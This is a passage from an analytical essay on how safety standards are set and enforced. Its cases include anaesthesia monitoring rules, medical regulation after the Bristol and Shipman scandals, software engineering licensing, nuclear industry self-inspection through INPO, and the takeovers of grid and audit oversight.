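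Most of the catastrophes involved breathing problems that nobody had noticed, according to *APSF 2023 Pierce Memorial Lecture Relates Anesthesia Monitoring and Technology* (Eichhorn, 2024). Many anaesthetised patients cannot breathe for themselves, so a ventilator pushes gas into their lungs through a tube. If the tube comes loose, or was put into the gullet instead of the windpipe, the patient can suffer brain damage within minutes. Some anaesthetists at the time checked the patient and the dials only about every five minutes, and a few left the room while the ventilator ran.

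The committee wrote a short set of rules. Gravenstein (1986), in *Is There Minimal Essential Monitoring*, reproduces most of the text, and Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues (1987), in *From the Literature*, add the requirement to stay with the patient:

- An anaesthetist must be present throughout.
- The anaesthetist must measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes.
- A screen must show the heart's electrical activity continuously.
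- Under general anaesthesia, the anaesthetist must monitor breathing and circulation continuously, each by at least one method from a list. Listening to breath sounds and feeling the pulse both count.
- When a ventilator is running, an alarm must sound if any part of the breathing system comes apart.
- An analyser must measure the oxygen in the breathing system and sound an alarm if it falls too low.
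- A means of taking the patient's temperature must be within reach.

Several rules allowed exceptions when compliance was clinically impractical, and the committee left out pain relief during labour. Most of the methods were cheap and familiar. The alarms addressed a weakness of older methods, which relied on a person's attention. Gravenstein mentions a story told by critics of the stethoscope, in which someone secretly clamped the tube and the anaesthetist failed to notice that the heartbeat was no longer audible.

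Gravenstein writes that Harvard's department adopted the rules on 25 March 1985 and revised them on 3 July, but Eichhorn gives 1 July as the date of adoption. Arizona's anaesthetists had published similar advice as guidelines that February. Harvard made its rules mandatory, and it called them "standards of practice" because a doctor who ignored a standard and injured a patient would almost certainly lose a malpractice suit. The committee expected resistance and met none, according to *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986), although Eichhorn later wrote that adoption took "some convincing". The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) adopted national standards on the same pattern in October 1986.

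Self-interest helped motivate the rules, because the anaesthetists were paying high insurance premiums. Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues also describe the rules as the profession's response to the threat of outside control. The committee did not balance different interests as an electrical code panel does, but its members had to pay when patients were harmed.

*Prevention of Intraoperative Anesthesia Accidents and Related Severe Injury through Safety Monitoring* (Eichhorn, 1989) compared accidents at the nine hospitals before and after the change. It covered patients who were healthy or mildly ill, and counted deaths, brain damage and cardiac arrests caused by the anaesthetic alone.

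| | January 1976 to June 1985 | July 1985 to June 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetics | 757,000 | 244,000 |
| Major accidents | 10 | 1 |
| Rate | 1 in 75,700 | 1 in 244,000 |

Eichhorn judged that the new monitoring would have prevented eight of the eleven accidents. Those eight include the only accident in the later period, which happened in August 1985, just after the rules came in.

The rate fell by about two-thirds, but eleven accidents are very few. If the rules had made no difference and the accidents had fallen at random across the million anaesthetics, the later period would still have had one accident or none about one time in five. Islam and Auerbach note in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, a review for the US government, that the difference was not statistically significant. Eichhorn replies that nobody could ever run a proper trial, because it would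 be unethical to leave a comparison group unmonitored and the trial would need an enormous number of patients. He is right about the numbers, since a trial would need roughly three million patients to have a good chance of detecting a fall of this size.

The study also had no control group, and drugs and training improved in the same years. Hospitals were also buying pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger and estimate the oxygen in the blood, and capnographs, which measure carbon dioxide in the breath and quickly reveal a misplaced breathing tube. Harvard's 1985 rules mentioned such devices only as options. Islam and Auerbach cite estimates that deaths from general anaesthesia in the United States had halved between the 1970s and the 1980s, and the later estimate dates from 1985, before the national standards existed. Eichhorn was evaluating rules he had helped write, and he himself decided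 which accidents they would have prevented.

Eichhorn reports that malpractice premiums for Harvard's anaesthetists fell by 66 per cent between 1986 and 1991. Premiums can fall for reasons unrelated to safety, so a comparison with other doctors is more useful. In a national study from the 1970s, anaesthesia accounted for about 3.5 per cent of malpractice claims and 11 per cent of their cost. *Anesthesiologists’ Malpractice Premiums Declining*, from the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, reports that by 1989 anaesthesia's share of claims at one large insurer was still 3.5 per cent, but its share of the cost was only 3.6 per cent. Injuries from anaesthesia had evidently become less severe relative to those in other specialties. Another insurer received 27 claims for serious lack of oxygen in the 18 months to the end of 1986 and none in 1988. These figures make chance an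 unlikely explanation, but they cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of the new devices, which spread across the country at the same time.

The largest trial of one of those devices randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to have a pulse oximeter or not. Islam and Auerbach report no difference in deaths or complications, although the oximeters did detect more episodes of low oxygen. But at Harvard's earlier accident rate, less than one major accident would be expected in a group of that size, so the trial could not have shown whether oximeters prevent such accidents. The monitoring standards very probably saved lives, since they guarded against what had harmed most of the known victims, but it is unknown how much of this was due to the written rule.

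The ASA changed its national standards as equipment became more widely available. In 1986 it only encouraged pulse oximeters, because many hospitals did not yet have them, and in 1989 it made them compulsory. Eichhorn thinks the ASA is very unlikely to write further detailed standards of this kind, partly because strict enforcement would give each one such heavy consequences in court.

### When doctors failed to police each other

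Surgeons at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, an English teaching hospital, operated on babies with heart defects, but nobody counted their accidents the way an insurer did for anaesthetists in Boston. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist who arrived in 1988, thought the operations took too long and too many of the babies died. He wrote to the hospital's chief executive in 1990 and later collected figures that supported his suspicion, but the operations went on. In January 1995 the doctors met on the evening before an operation on 18-month-old Joshua Loveday. Bolsin objected, but his colleagues agreed to go ahead, and the boy died.

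A public inquiry led by Ian Kennedy, a law professor, estimated in 2001 that between 1991 and 1995 Bristol had 30 to 35 more deaths after open-heart surgery on babies under one than a typical English unit would have had. The hospital had plenty of data, but the profession had never agreed what death rate was unacceptable, and no one had settled who should check. The Royal College of Surgeons thought the health service was monitoring the unit, and the health service's advisers thought the college might be. It took the GMC until 1998, three years after Joshua Loveday's death, to strike off one of the surgeons and the chief executive, who was also a doctor.

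Harold Shipman, a general practitioner in the north of England, murdered about 250 of his patients between 1971 and 1998, according to the public inquiry led by the judge Janet Smith. In 1976 a court had convicted him of forging prescriptions to obtain pethidine, an opioid to which he was addicted. The General Medical Council sent him a warning letter and let him keep his registration, and he committed nearly all the murders after that. Forged prescriptions were weak evidence that a doctor would kill, so it would be unfair to blame the council for all the murders that followed. But from its handling of other doctors, Smith concluded in a 2004 report that the council had too often put doctors' interests ahead of patients' safety, partly because doctors elected most of its members.

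Other doctors did eventually suspect Shipman. In March 1998 Linda Reynolds, a general practitioner at a nearby surgery, told the coroner that his patients were dying at an alarming rate. The police investigated briefly and closed the case without checking his criminal record, and he killed three more people before his arrest that September. David Spiegelhalter, a statistician who worked on both inquiries, later calculated with colleagues that a running comparison of death rates could have given grounds for suspicion in the 1980s. In both scandals, counting outcomes would have protected patients better than relying on colleagues' opinions, because colleagues either trusted the doctor or had reasons to keep quiet.

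The government changed the council's membership in stages. Before 2003 it had 104 members, and doctors held about three-quarters of the seats, far above the one-third that the NFPA normally allows any interest on an electrical code panel. The 2003 council had 35 members, 19 of them elected by doctors. Since 2009 the Privy Council, a formal arm of government, has appointed all the members, with equal numbers of doctors and lay people, originally twelve of each and now six.

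Until the standard of proof changed in 2008, a panel had to be sure that a doctor had done what the complaint alleged, as a jury must be in a criminal trial. Now it only has to find the allegation more likely than not. A panel that thought an allegation 80 per cent likely to be true would have had to clear the doctor under the old standard, but would have to find the allegation proved under the new one. The change protects patients but leads to more findings against innocent doctors, which is a reasonable trade-off if the main purpose of the hearing is to prevent harm rather than to punish.

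In 2012 the GMC also introduced revalidation, in which it decides every five years, largely from yearly appraisals, whether a doctor may keep practising. Shipman was popular with his patients and might well have passed. The reforms have not ensured that colleagues' warnings are acted on either. Staff at a hospital near Birmingham raised concerns about the breast surgeon Ian Paterson in 2003, but he kept operating there until 2011. A court later convicted him of wounding patients with unnecessary surgery.

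The General Medical Council (GMC) began as self-government by doctors and is now close to a public regulator that takes medical advice. Its own accountability is still under discussion. The Department of Health and Social Care opened a consultation on a new legal framework, *Reforming the General Medical Council legislative framework* (2026), in March 2026. A second consultation, *Reconsultation on reforming the General Medical Council's legislative framework* (2026), followed in December and concerns the oversight of the GMC's decisions on whether doctors are fit to practise.

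### The licensed engineer and the industrial exemption

American states began licensing engineers partly in response to disasters. Texas did so in 1937, months after a gas explosion at a school in New London killed nearly 300 people, most of them children. Licensed engineers have a duty to the public that ordinary employees do not. Under the National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics, members must "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in a way that endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority.

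State agencies approve designs for roads, buildings and similar works only if a licensed engineer has signed them. The engineer who signs accepts legal liability for the whole design, even if hundreds of people worked on it. In 1981 two suspended walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. A change to the steel rods had doubled the load on a critical connection, and the engineers had missed this. One of them had sealed the drawings, so Missouri's licensing board knew whom to hold responsible. It revoked his licence and that of the engineer who had run the project.

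Most American engineers never sign a pledge to put the public first, and people can design cars, aircraft and medical devices without doing so. Nearly all states exempt engineers employed in industry from licensing, along with federal employees, according to *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed* in Communications of the ACM. In 2001 about 40 per cent of civil engineers held a licence, against about 10 per cent of electrical engineers. The rationale is that manufacturers answer for their products through lawsuits and product regulation, so the state need not vet each designer.

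### Why the licensing of software engineers failed

Texas decided in 1998 to license software engineers. Its engineering board asked two professional societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Computer Society of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), to help define what an examination should test. The ACM's governing council voted against licensing in May 1999 because it thought licensing was premature and would not make software more reliable. Over the following year, an ACM task force led by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, both specialists in software safety, examined licensing for safety-critical systems and unanimously opposed it too. After reviewing the task force's report, the council pulled out of the two societies' joint committee in June 2000 because it thought the committee had become too concerned with licensing, as Communications of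 the ACM reported.

Some of the task force's objections were administrative. Every applicant for an engineering licence had to take an eight-hour examination that covered chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which few programmers study. A developer might need a licence in every state where a program was used. The examiners updated the examination about every three years, too slowly for computing, and lawsuits from failed candidates had led them to use only multiple-choice questions. A determined legislature could have fixed most of this with a separate licence and a better examination.

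The lack of an agreed body of knowledge was harder to fix. An IEEE committee was trying to write one, but it had left out the skills that safety-critical software requires. Researchers had scientifically tested few of the methods programmers used, so experts had little basis for deciding which ones a competent person must know. The ACM's council also feared that the public would read a licence as a guarantee of reliable software, which nobody could give. Parnas answers that examiners should test what people can do, because facts about particular tools soon go out of date, while a small set of basic principles lasts.

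Parnas has the stronger argument in principle, although a test of abilities still needs examiners who agree on what good work looks like. The council opposed licensing because no form of it would "ensure public safety", in the words of an article in Communications of the ACM. That standard is too strict, since no licence can ensure safety, and medical licensing did not stop Shipman from murdering his patients. The council should have asked whether licensing would reduce harm by enough to justify its drawbacks.

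On that test, the industrial exemption was the task force's strongest point. Companies write nearly all safety-critical software, so a licence would have covered some consultants and teachers but almost nobody whose mistakes could kill. In *Communications of the ACM*, Kennedy and Vardi, two professors at Rice University, similarly doubted that licences for individuals would improve software that companies produce. Supporters of licensing could reply that legislators should remove the exemption. Parnas (2002), in *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada*, pointed out that software had replaced mechanical and electrical parts in aircraft and medical devices, so the reasons for licensing engineers also applied to software designers.

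The task force also worried about lawsuits. American courts had refused to hear malpractice claims against programmers because programming was not a licensed profession. Licensing would expose programmers to these claims, and judges, juries and insurers might then decide what counts as good engineering. Anaesthetists had faced the same danger and turned it to their advantage by writing a few clear rules for what a careful practitioner does. They could do this because they agreed on the rules, whereas software engineers would have gone to court without written rules.

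Supporters of a software engineering licensing exam eventually got one. NSPE, two IEEE bodies and the Texas board developed it, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), and the first candidates sat it in 2013. Only 81 people took it over the first five sittings, in a country with more than a million software developers, and 19 registered for April 2018. NCEES, the national council that runs engineering exams, reviews any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates twice in a row, and it withdrew this one after April 2019.

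Those numbers do not show whether licensing would have made software safer. Hardly any developers needed the licence to get work, and employers did not ask for it, so developers had little reason to spend years qualifying. The episode is better evidence for Parnas's point about legislation, since a voluntary licence attracts few people when the law reserves no work for licence holders.

### What a personal licence depends on

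Licensing works best where one person's work can be separated from everyone else's. An anaesthetist is responsible for a particular patient during a particular operation. Bristol was a harder case, because a baby's survival depended on the cardiologists, the intensive care and the organisation of the hospital as well as on the surgeon. Civil engineers solve the problem by making one person answer for the whole design, which is fair only if that person can understand and check it. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which Parnas cites as a failure of software design, the software largely did what its specification required. The fatal choice was to let it push the nose down based on a single sensor, and licensing only the programmers would not have covered the people who made that choice.

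Examiners and disciplinary panels must also agree on what competence is, but they can do so without scientific proof. Gravenstein wrote in 1986 that anaesthetists would "search in vain" for evidence that any set of monitoring rules helped the average patient, but they could describe how patients died and name precautions that nearly all of them accepted. Bristol's surgeons had figures but no agreed limit, so each bad year could be excused. Any licence for AI engineers, such as the one Sharma proposes, would need an agreed definition of competence before anyone could decide whether AI developers form a profession in the same sense.

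Finally, the licence holder must be able to refuse an employer. The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against flying in the cold. Their managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. No law required a licensed engineer to approve the launch. Where the law does require a licensed engineer's signature, an employer who dismisses an objecting engineer must find another licence holder willing to take the same risk. Parnas expects some employers to oppose licensing because people who think their only job is to please the company are easier to manage. But a licence gives limited protection against the holder's own profession. Bolsin, who was right about Bristol, found his career in Britain blocked and moved to Australia.

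## How voluntary standards become binding, and when governments take over

Most technical standards start without legal force, unlike medical licences, which the law requires for certain work. Firms comply because an insurer, a customer, a testing laboratory, an inspector or a court can make it expensive not to. This pressure has been enough in some fields, but in others the government eventually took over, usually after a disaster.

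### Insurers, buyers and laboratories

An insurer can refuse to cover a firm that ignores a standard, or charge it a higher premium. It can also write the standard into the policy, so that a firm that breaches it may have a claim denied. These threats work only when the firm needs insurance and no rival insurer offers easier terms. Banks often add to the pressure, because they rarely lend against a building that nobody will insure.

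Large customers can name a standard in their contracts, and suppliers that want the order must then comply. A supplier may find it cheaper to build everything to that standard than to run two production lines. The US government is an especially large customer, and since 1996 federal law has required its agencies to use standards from private consensus bodies where practical. But customers rarely use this power to protect anyone except themselves.

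Buyers who cannot judge a product often rely on certification. A laboratory tests samples, checks the factory from time to time and lets the manufacturer print the laboratory's mark on the product. The mark becomes close to compulsory when a regulator insists on it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, requires employers to use certified equipment for many purposes and recognises private laboratories to certify it. OSHA's *Appropriate Test Standards* lists the standards these laboratories may use, which cover products including fuses, fire doors, gas cookers and musical instruments. UL, the NFPA and the IEEE wrote many of them. Others come from FM, the testing arm of an insurer that grew out of New England's factory insurance companies.

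The manufacturer pays the laboratory and can take its business to a competitor, which gives the laboratory a reason to be lenient. OSHA audits the laboratories to counter this and can withdraw their recognition. But the laboratories do not always do the testing themselves. OSHA's 2012 entry for UL, *Underwriters Laboratories Inc. (UL)*, allowed the laboratory to accept test data from organisations that were not independent.

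### Inspectors and legislators

Local inspectors have the most power before a building opens. They can withhold a permit or forbid anyone to move in until the wiring passes, and in many places the power company will not connect the supply until the inspector approves. A developer with a loan to repay will usually fix the fault rather than argue. Once people have moved in, the inspector may never return.

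Inspectors can enforce a private code because a law cites it, which is called incorporation by reference. The law normally names a particular edition. If it covered whatever the committee published next, a private body could change the law by itself, which courts in many states would not allow. Federal agencies are also limited to citing a specific edition. The law therefore lags behind new editions. OSHA's rules on flammable liquids, for example, derive from a 1969 edition of an NFPA code that the association has revised many times since.

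Legislators can also reject part of a code. Since 2009 the model code for American houses has called for sprinklers in new homes, but after home builders objected to the cost, only California and Maryland required them statewide. Voters can remove the politicians who made that choice, which is an advantage over automatic adoption even if some of their choices lead to deaths.

Citizens need to be able to read the laws that bind them, yet standards bodies hold copyright in their codes and sell copies to pay for the drafting. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that a non-profit group could post standards online for free once a law had cited them. The NFPA was one of the bodies that had sued the group.

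### Negligence and the case of the missing radios

A firm is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and somebody suffers harm as a result. Courts need some measure of reasonable care, and an industry's standards or habits are a convenient one. A firm that fell below them will struggle to defend itself. But a firm that did what everyone else did can still be found negligent, as an American court ruled in 1932.

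In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were each towing three coal barges north from Virginia. Around midnight on 8 March they passed the Delaware Breakwater, a sheltered anchorage, in fair weather. The next day a gale blew up off New Jersey, and each tug lost the last barge in its line. The government's weather service broadcast forecasts by radio at ten each morning and evening. Four other tows had taken shelter at the breakwater, partly because their captains had heard the morning forecast or something like it. The evening forecast predicted worse weather. The captains of the two tugs heard neither forecast, because the owner had not supplied radios and their own sets were broken. The captain of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard a report like the evening one.

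In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the tug owner's best argument was that few companies supplied radios to their tugs. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, held the tugs liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an adequate set was cheap and fairly reliable, and that a tug towing a half-mile string of heavy barges was unusually exposed to weather. He wrote that a "whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". The tug owner had to pay only half the barge owner's loss because the barges had leaked and their pumps had failed.

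Hand's famous remark went further than the case required, because he also said there was no custom about radios at all, since some tugs had them and others did not. Later courts have still followed the broader principle, and in 2013 another appeals court held that even formal industry standards do not settle whether a firm was negligent. Courts give doctors more latitude and usually judge them by what their profession does, which is why the Harvard anaesthetists' written rules carried such weight. But in 1974 Washington's supreme court held eye doctors negligent for not testing a woman under 40 for glaucoma, although their profession did not call for routine tests at that age.

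The principle stops an industry from protecting itself by agreeing on a low standard. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and the victim must prove what caused it. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the worst disasters.

### How nuclear operators came to inspect each other

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the cooling water, and about half the reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped. Operators at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, had dealt with a similar stuck valve 18 months earlier, but the lesson had not reached Three Mile Island.

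A presidential commission said the nuclear industry must "set and police its own standards of excellence", alongside stricter public regulation. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a US nuclear plant has belonged to it since.

Reactor operators had several reasons to act together. The federal Price-Anderson Act requires every operator to contribute to the damages after a serious accident at any plant. Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, calls this a "suicide pact" and credits it with the creation of INPO, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, since the law had already been in place for several years. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* adds that the industry's reputation depends on its worst performer and that no plant can run without government permission. *Hostages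 of Each Other*, Rees's book and the main academic account of INPO, takes its title from the idea that operators depend on one another's safety.

INPO's board would fail the NFPA's test of balance, which normally limits any one interest to a third of the seats. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes a board of fourteen members, all utility executives, with outsiders on a separate council that only gives advice. INPO does stay out of lobbying, because promoting nuclear power would damage its credibility as an inspector.

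The inspections are demanding. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter in the report of the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how they worked at the time. A team of about twenty inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that inspection alone. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site watching people work and testing operators in a simulator, and another week or two writing up their findings. They looked for good practice, not just compliance with federal rules, and the utility had to say how it would fix each problem.

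INPO then rated the plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and read out every plant's rating. About 40 per cent received a 1, which one former executive compared to an Academy Award. Most of the rest received a 2. The chief executive of a plant rated 4 had to explain the rating to the others on the spot.

Plants with top ratings also pay lower insurance premiums. The utilities jointly own the insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers plants against damage and lost power. NEIL's staff may read the ratings at INPO's office but may not take copies. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equally good oversight, and would probably lose its cover. INPO can suspend a member, but as of 2007 it had never needed to.

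The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and can shut them down, backs up both. If INPO finds a defect that the law requires a utility to report, INPO must make sure somebody reports it.

### What happened at Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known confrontation was with Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a letter to a committee of the utility's board, and the utility's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988). INPO found declining performance in December 1984 and gave the plant a rating of 5 a year later. In late 1986 it saw some improvement and improved the rating to 4. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. Witnesses told the company's investigators that everyone in the control room was once asleep,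 and that operators had played video games and held rubber-band fights.

The plant kept running for more than a year after its rating of 5. General Electric engineers, whom the utility had hired to improve the operators' conduct, told the NRC about the sleeping after telling the utility's managers without success. *Changing Business as Usual* credits INPO's inspectors with the discovery and adds that a 5 triggers a shutdown, but Pate's letter supports neither claim in this case.

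INPO had more influence after the shutdown. An industry panel it had assembled criticised the utility's recovery plan, and Pate told the board that head office was at fault as well as the operators. Austin resigned in February 1988, soon after the letter became public. Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1988) notes that the NRC then imposed its largest fine to date on the company, $1.25 million, and for the first time fined individual operators. The NRC's order and a public scandal changed the company's leadership within a year, after three years of private warnings had failed to do so.

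### Whether INPO made reactors safer

By INPO's account, the typical American plant in the early 1980s produced 63 per cent of the power it could have and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced over 91 per cent, and most had no such shutdowns in a year. Workers' radiation doses and industrial accidents had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier level.

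INPO cannot take all the credit. After Three Mile Island, the NRC demanded better training, control rooms and equipment. Later, deregulated electricity markets rewarded plants that ran for more hours, and a few specialised companies bought many of the plants. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to the protesters who opposed new plants. Even INPO's Jeff Place, in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), gives the utilities' staff "the bulk of the credit". All the utilities joined INPO at the start, so there is no group of similar plants outside it for comparison.

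The absence of another meltdown since Three Mile Island is only weak evidence that American reactors became safer. They had run for about 500 years combined before the accident and have run for nearly 5,000 since. If the risk per year had never changed, there would still be about a one in ten chance that a single accident would fall in those first 500 years. The risk probably did fall, but this record cannot show by how much or why.

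INPO's inspectors have also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it. The same plant had a different failure in 1985, less than a year after a special NRC team examined its management. According to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, the NRC responded by giving up such management evaluations and inspecting the machinery itself. INPO's evaluations resembled the ones the NRC gave up, so they may have had the same weakness.

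On balance, INPO very likely helped, because it spread lessons that had previously stayed at one plant. Utilities also had a financial interest in the improvement. Place estimates that recovering from a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so a plant with six a year would lose about $60 million at today's prices. An industry has less reason to set up something like INPO when safety costs money without saving any.

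### The objection to secrecy

People who live near a nuclear plant cannot find out its INPO rating. INPO told the GAO that publicity would make staff less candid with inspectors and encourage utilities to defend themselves instead of looking for faults. In 1984, a public interest group asked the NRC for some of INPO's safety reports, and the resulting case lasted eight years. The Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) reports that a federal appeals court voted seven to four to let the NRC withhold business information that a company supplies voluntarily and would not normally publish.

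A public regulator can become more secretive when it relies on a private body. In 1991 the GAO found that about twelve times in two years the NRC had decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry in private. One of these notices would have covered faulty settings on relief valves at three plants. The NRC issued about 90 notices a year, so it withheld roughly one in sixteen. The GAO recommended that it publish them all. The GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, although the NRC had cut one type of inspection in 1982 because INPO was doing similar work.

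INPO's argument about candour is a stronger reason to keep ratings private than to keep warnings private. INPO already removes a plant's name before it circulates a warning to other utilities, so publishing the warning would embarrass nobody. Private ratings are defensible as long as a public agency inspects the same plants and publishes what it finds.

That safeguard is getting weaker. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and that its chair, Ho Nieh, justifies this by pointing to the industry's own strong safety culture. Nieh calls INPO's process "way more intrusive" than anything the NRC does. But only one of nine companies in a government programme for new types of reactor had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit. Many of these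 firms have never run a reactor and may see INPO as a cost, but an accident at one of their plants would damage the whole industry.

### How public regulation compares

Private bodies often have more expertise than government agencies. INPO matches industry salaries and borrows staff from the utilities, while government pay scales make it hard for an agency to hire the same people. Private bodies can also act faster. INPO sent out its warning about the relief valves while the NRC was still drafting its own. But private bodies need their members to agree in order to move quickly, and members who dislike a rule can delay it for years. A regulator that already has legal power can act in a day, as the NRC did at Peach Bottom.

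Public agencies have a better claim to legitimacy. They normally have to publish proposed rules, consider comments and defend their decisions in court, whereas INPO answers to the companies it inspects. But officials can be secretive too. The Pennsylvania commissioner who wrote to the NRC about Peach Bottom's fines complained of "regulatory oversight in secret", referring to the NRC's private contacts with the utility.

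The difference in cost between INPO and the NRC is smaller than it looks. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, mostly from its members. The NRC spent about ten times as much, but it did much more, including licensing. It also recovered most of its budget from the companies it licensed. Electricity customers ultimately paid for a large part of both budgets.

Only the state can fine an unwilling firm or imprison someone, and self-policing without that threat has a poor record. *Changing Business as Usual* gives two examples. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" when he ended it in 2008, after the banks had badly misjudged the housing market. Electric utilities wrote a voluntary plan for storing coal ash, and the federal environmental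 agency held off regulating the ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water.

The dam belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which also ran nuclear plants and was a member of INPO. The company accepted intrusive inspections of its reactors, while its ash ponds had far less oversight. It faced little penalty for neglecting ash, and a spill at one utility did little harm to the others. These incentives seem to explain the difference better than the company's general attitude to safety.

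### Two takeovers: the power grid and company audits

Grid companies depend on each other even more directly than nuclear operators do, because a failure on one network can spread to its neighbours within minutes. After a blackout in 1965 cut power to about 30 million people, the companies set up what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). It wrote operating rules that companies promised to follow, but nobody could fine a company that broke them.

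On 14 August 2003 several of FirstEnergy's power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the company had let grow too tall. Its alarm software had failed, so its operators did not realise how serious the situation was. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A joint US-Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy had broken several of NERC's rules, and its first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory. NERC had wanted this for years. Congress agreed in 2005, and the rules became binding in 2007.

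The government took over enforcement, but the industry's experts still draft most of the rules. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves the rules or sends them back, and a violation can cost more than $1 million a day.

Some advice stayed voluntary, with bad results. After a freeze disabled power plants in Texas in 2011, FERC and NERC urged the plants' owners to protect equipment against the cold, but NERC published guidance instead of a binding rule. In February 2021 a longer freeze cut power to more than 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses, and the state counted 246 deaths from the storm. Mandatory cold-weather rules followed. Having them earlier might not have prevented the blackout, which also involved frozen gas supplies, but many plants had failed in ways the 2011 advice covered.

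In auditing, the government also took over writing the standards. An auditor checks a company's accounts on behalf of its investors. Until 2003, the accountants' association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, wrote the auditing standards, and large audit firms reviewed each other's procedures every three years. Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that hid large debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, Andersen earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron. Weeks after the bankruptcy, a rival firm, Deloitte, gave Andersen's procedures a clean review.

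By 2002 Congress no longer trusted the association to police the profession, and it responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the SEC supervises. The board writes audit standards for listed companies, inspects audit firms and can fine or ban them. No more than two of its five members may be accountants. It still drew on the association's knowledge. It had no standards of its own at first, so it adopted the association's, and some stayed in force for two decades.

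Accountants and nuclear operators both used peer review, but their incentives differed. A nuclear operator suffers if a plant it has inspected melts down, whereas the other big accounting firms took over Andersen's clients when it collapsed. Auditors also depend on fees from the companies they check, so a strict auditor risks losing the work. The new board's inspectors have been much stricter than rival firms were. In 2023 they found serious deficiencies in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed, although they select many audits because they are riskier.

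### When the public regulator relied on the company

Public oversight can fail too, as it did before two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the legal power that NERC lacked, but it had long let manufacturers' engineers approve parts of a design on its behalf. These engineers had once reported to the FAA, but under a system that Boeing adopted in 2009, they reported to company managers. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who took part. In a 2016 survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

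During testing, Boeing made the flight-control software behind both crashes much more powerful. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know this and agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the officials.

Delegation explains only part of what went wrong. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

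In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual engineers who act for it and banned managers from interfering with those engineers. Congress did not end delegation, because the FAA could not have hired enough people to replace the engineers.

### When a voluntary regime is enough

| | Nuclear plants | Grid before 2007 | Audits before 2003 | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checked the work | INPO and staff from other utilities | Regional groups of grid companies | A rival audit firm | Boeing employees, with FAA oversight |
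| Would the checkers suffer if the firm failed? | Yes | Yes | No, they might gain its clients | Yes, but strictness could also hurt their careers |
| Who could punish or stop the firm | The NRC, and in effect the insurer | Nobody, for breaking a reliability rule | The SEC, usually after the harm | The FAA |

Shared risk is not enough, since the grid companies had plenty of it and still let trees grow into power lines. Legal power is not enough either, since the FAA had it. The nuclear arrangement combined shared risk, a regulator that could close the plant, and inspectors who knew the work and did not report to the plant's managers. Even so, the Peach Bottom operators slept during many shifts before anyone stopped them.

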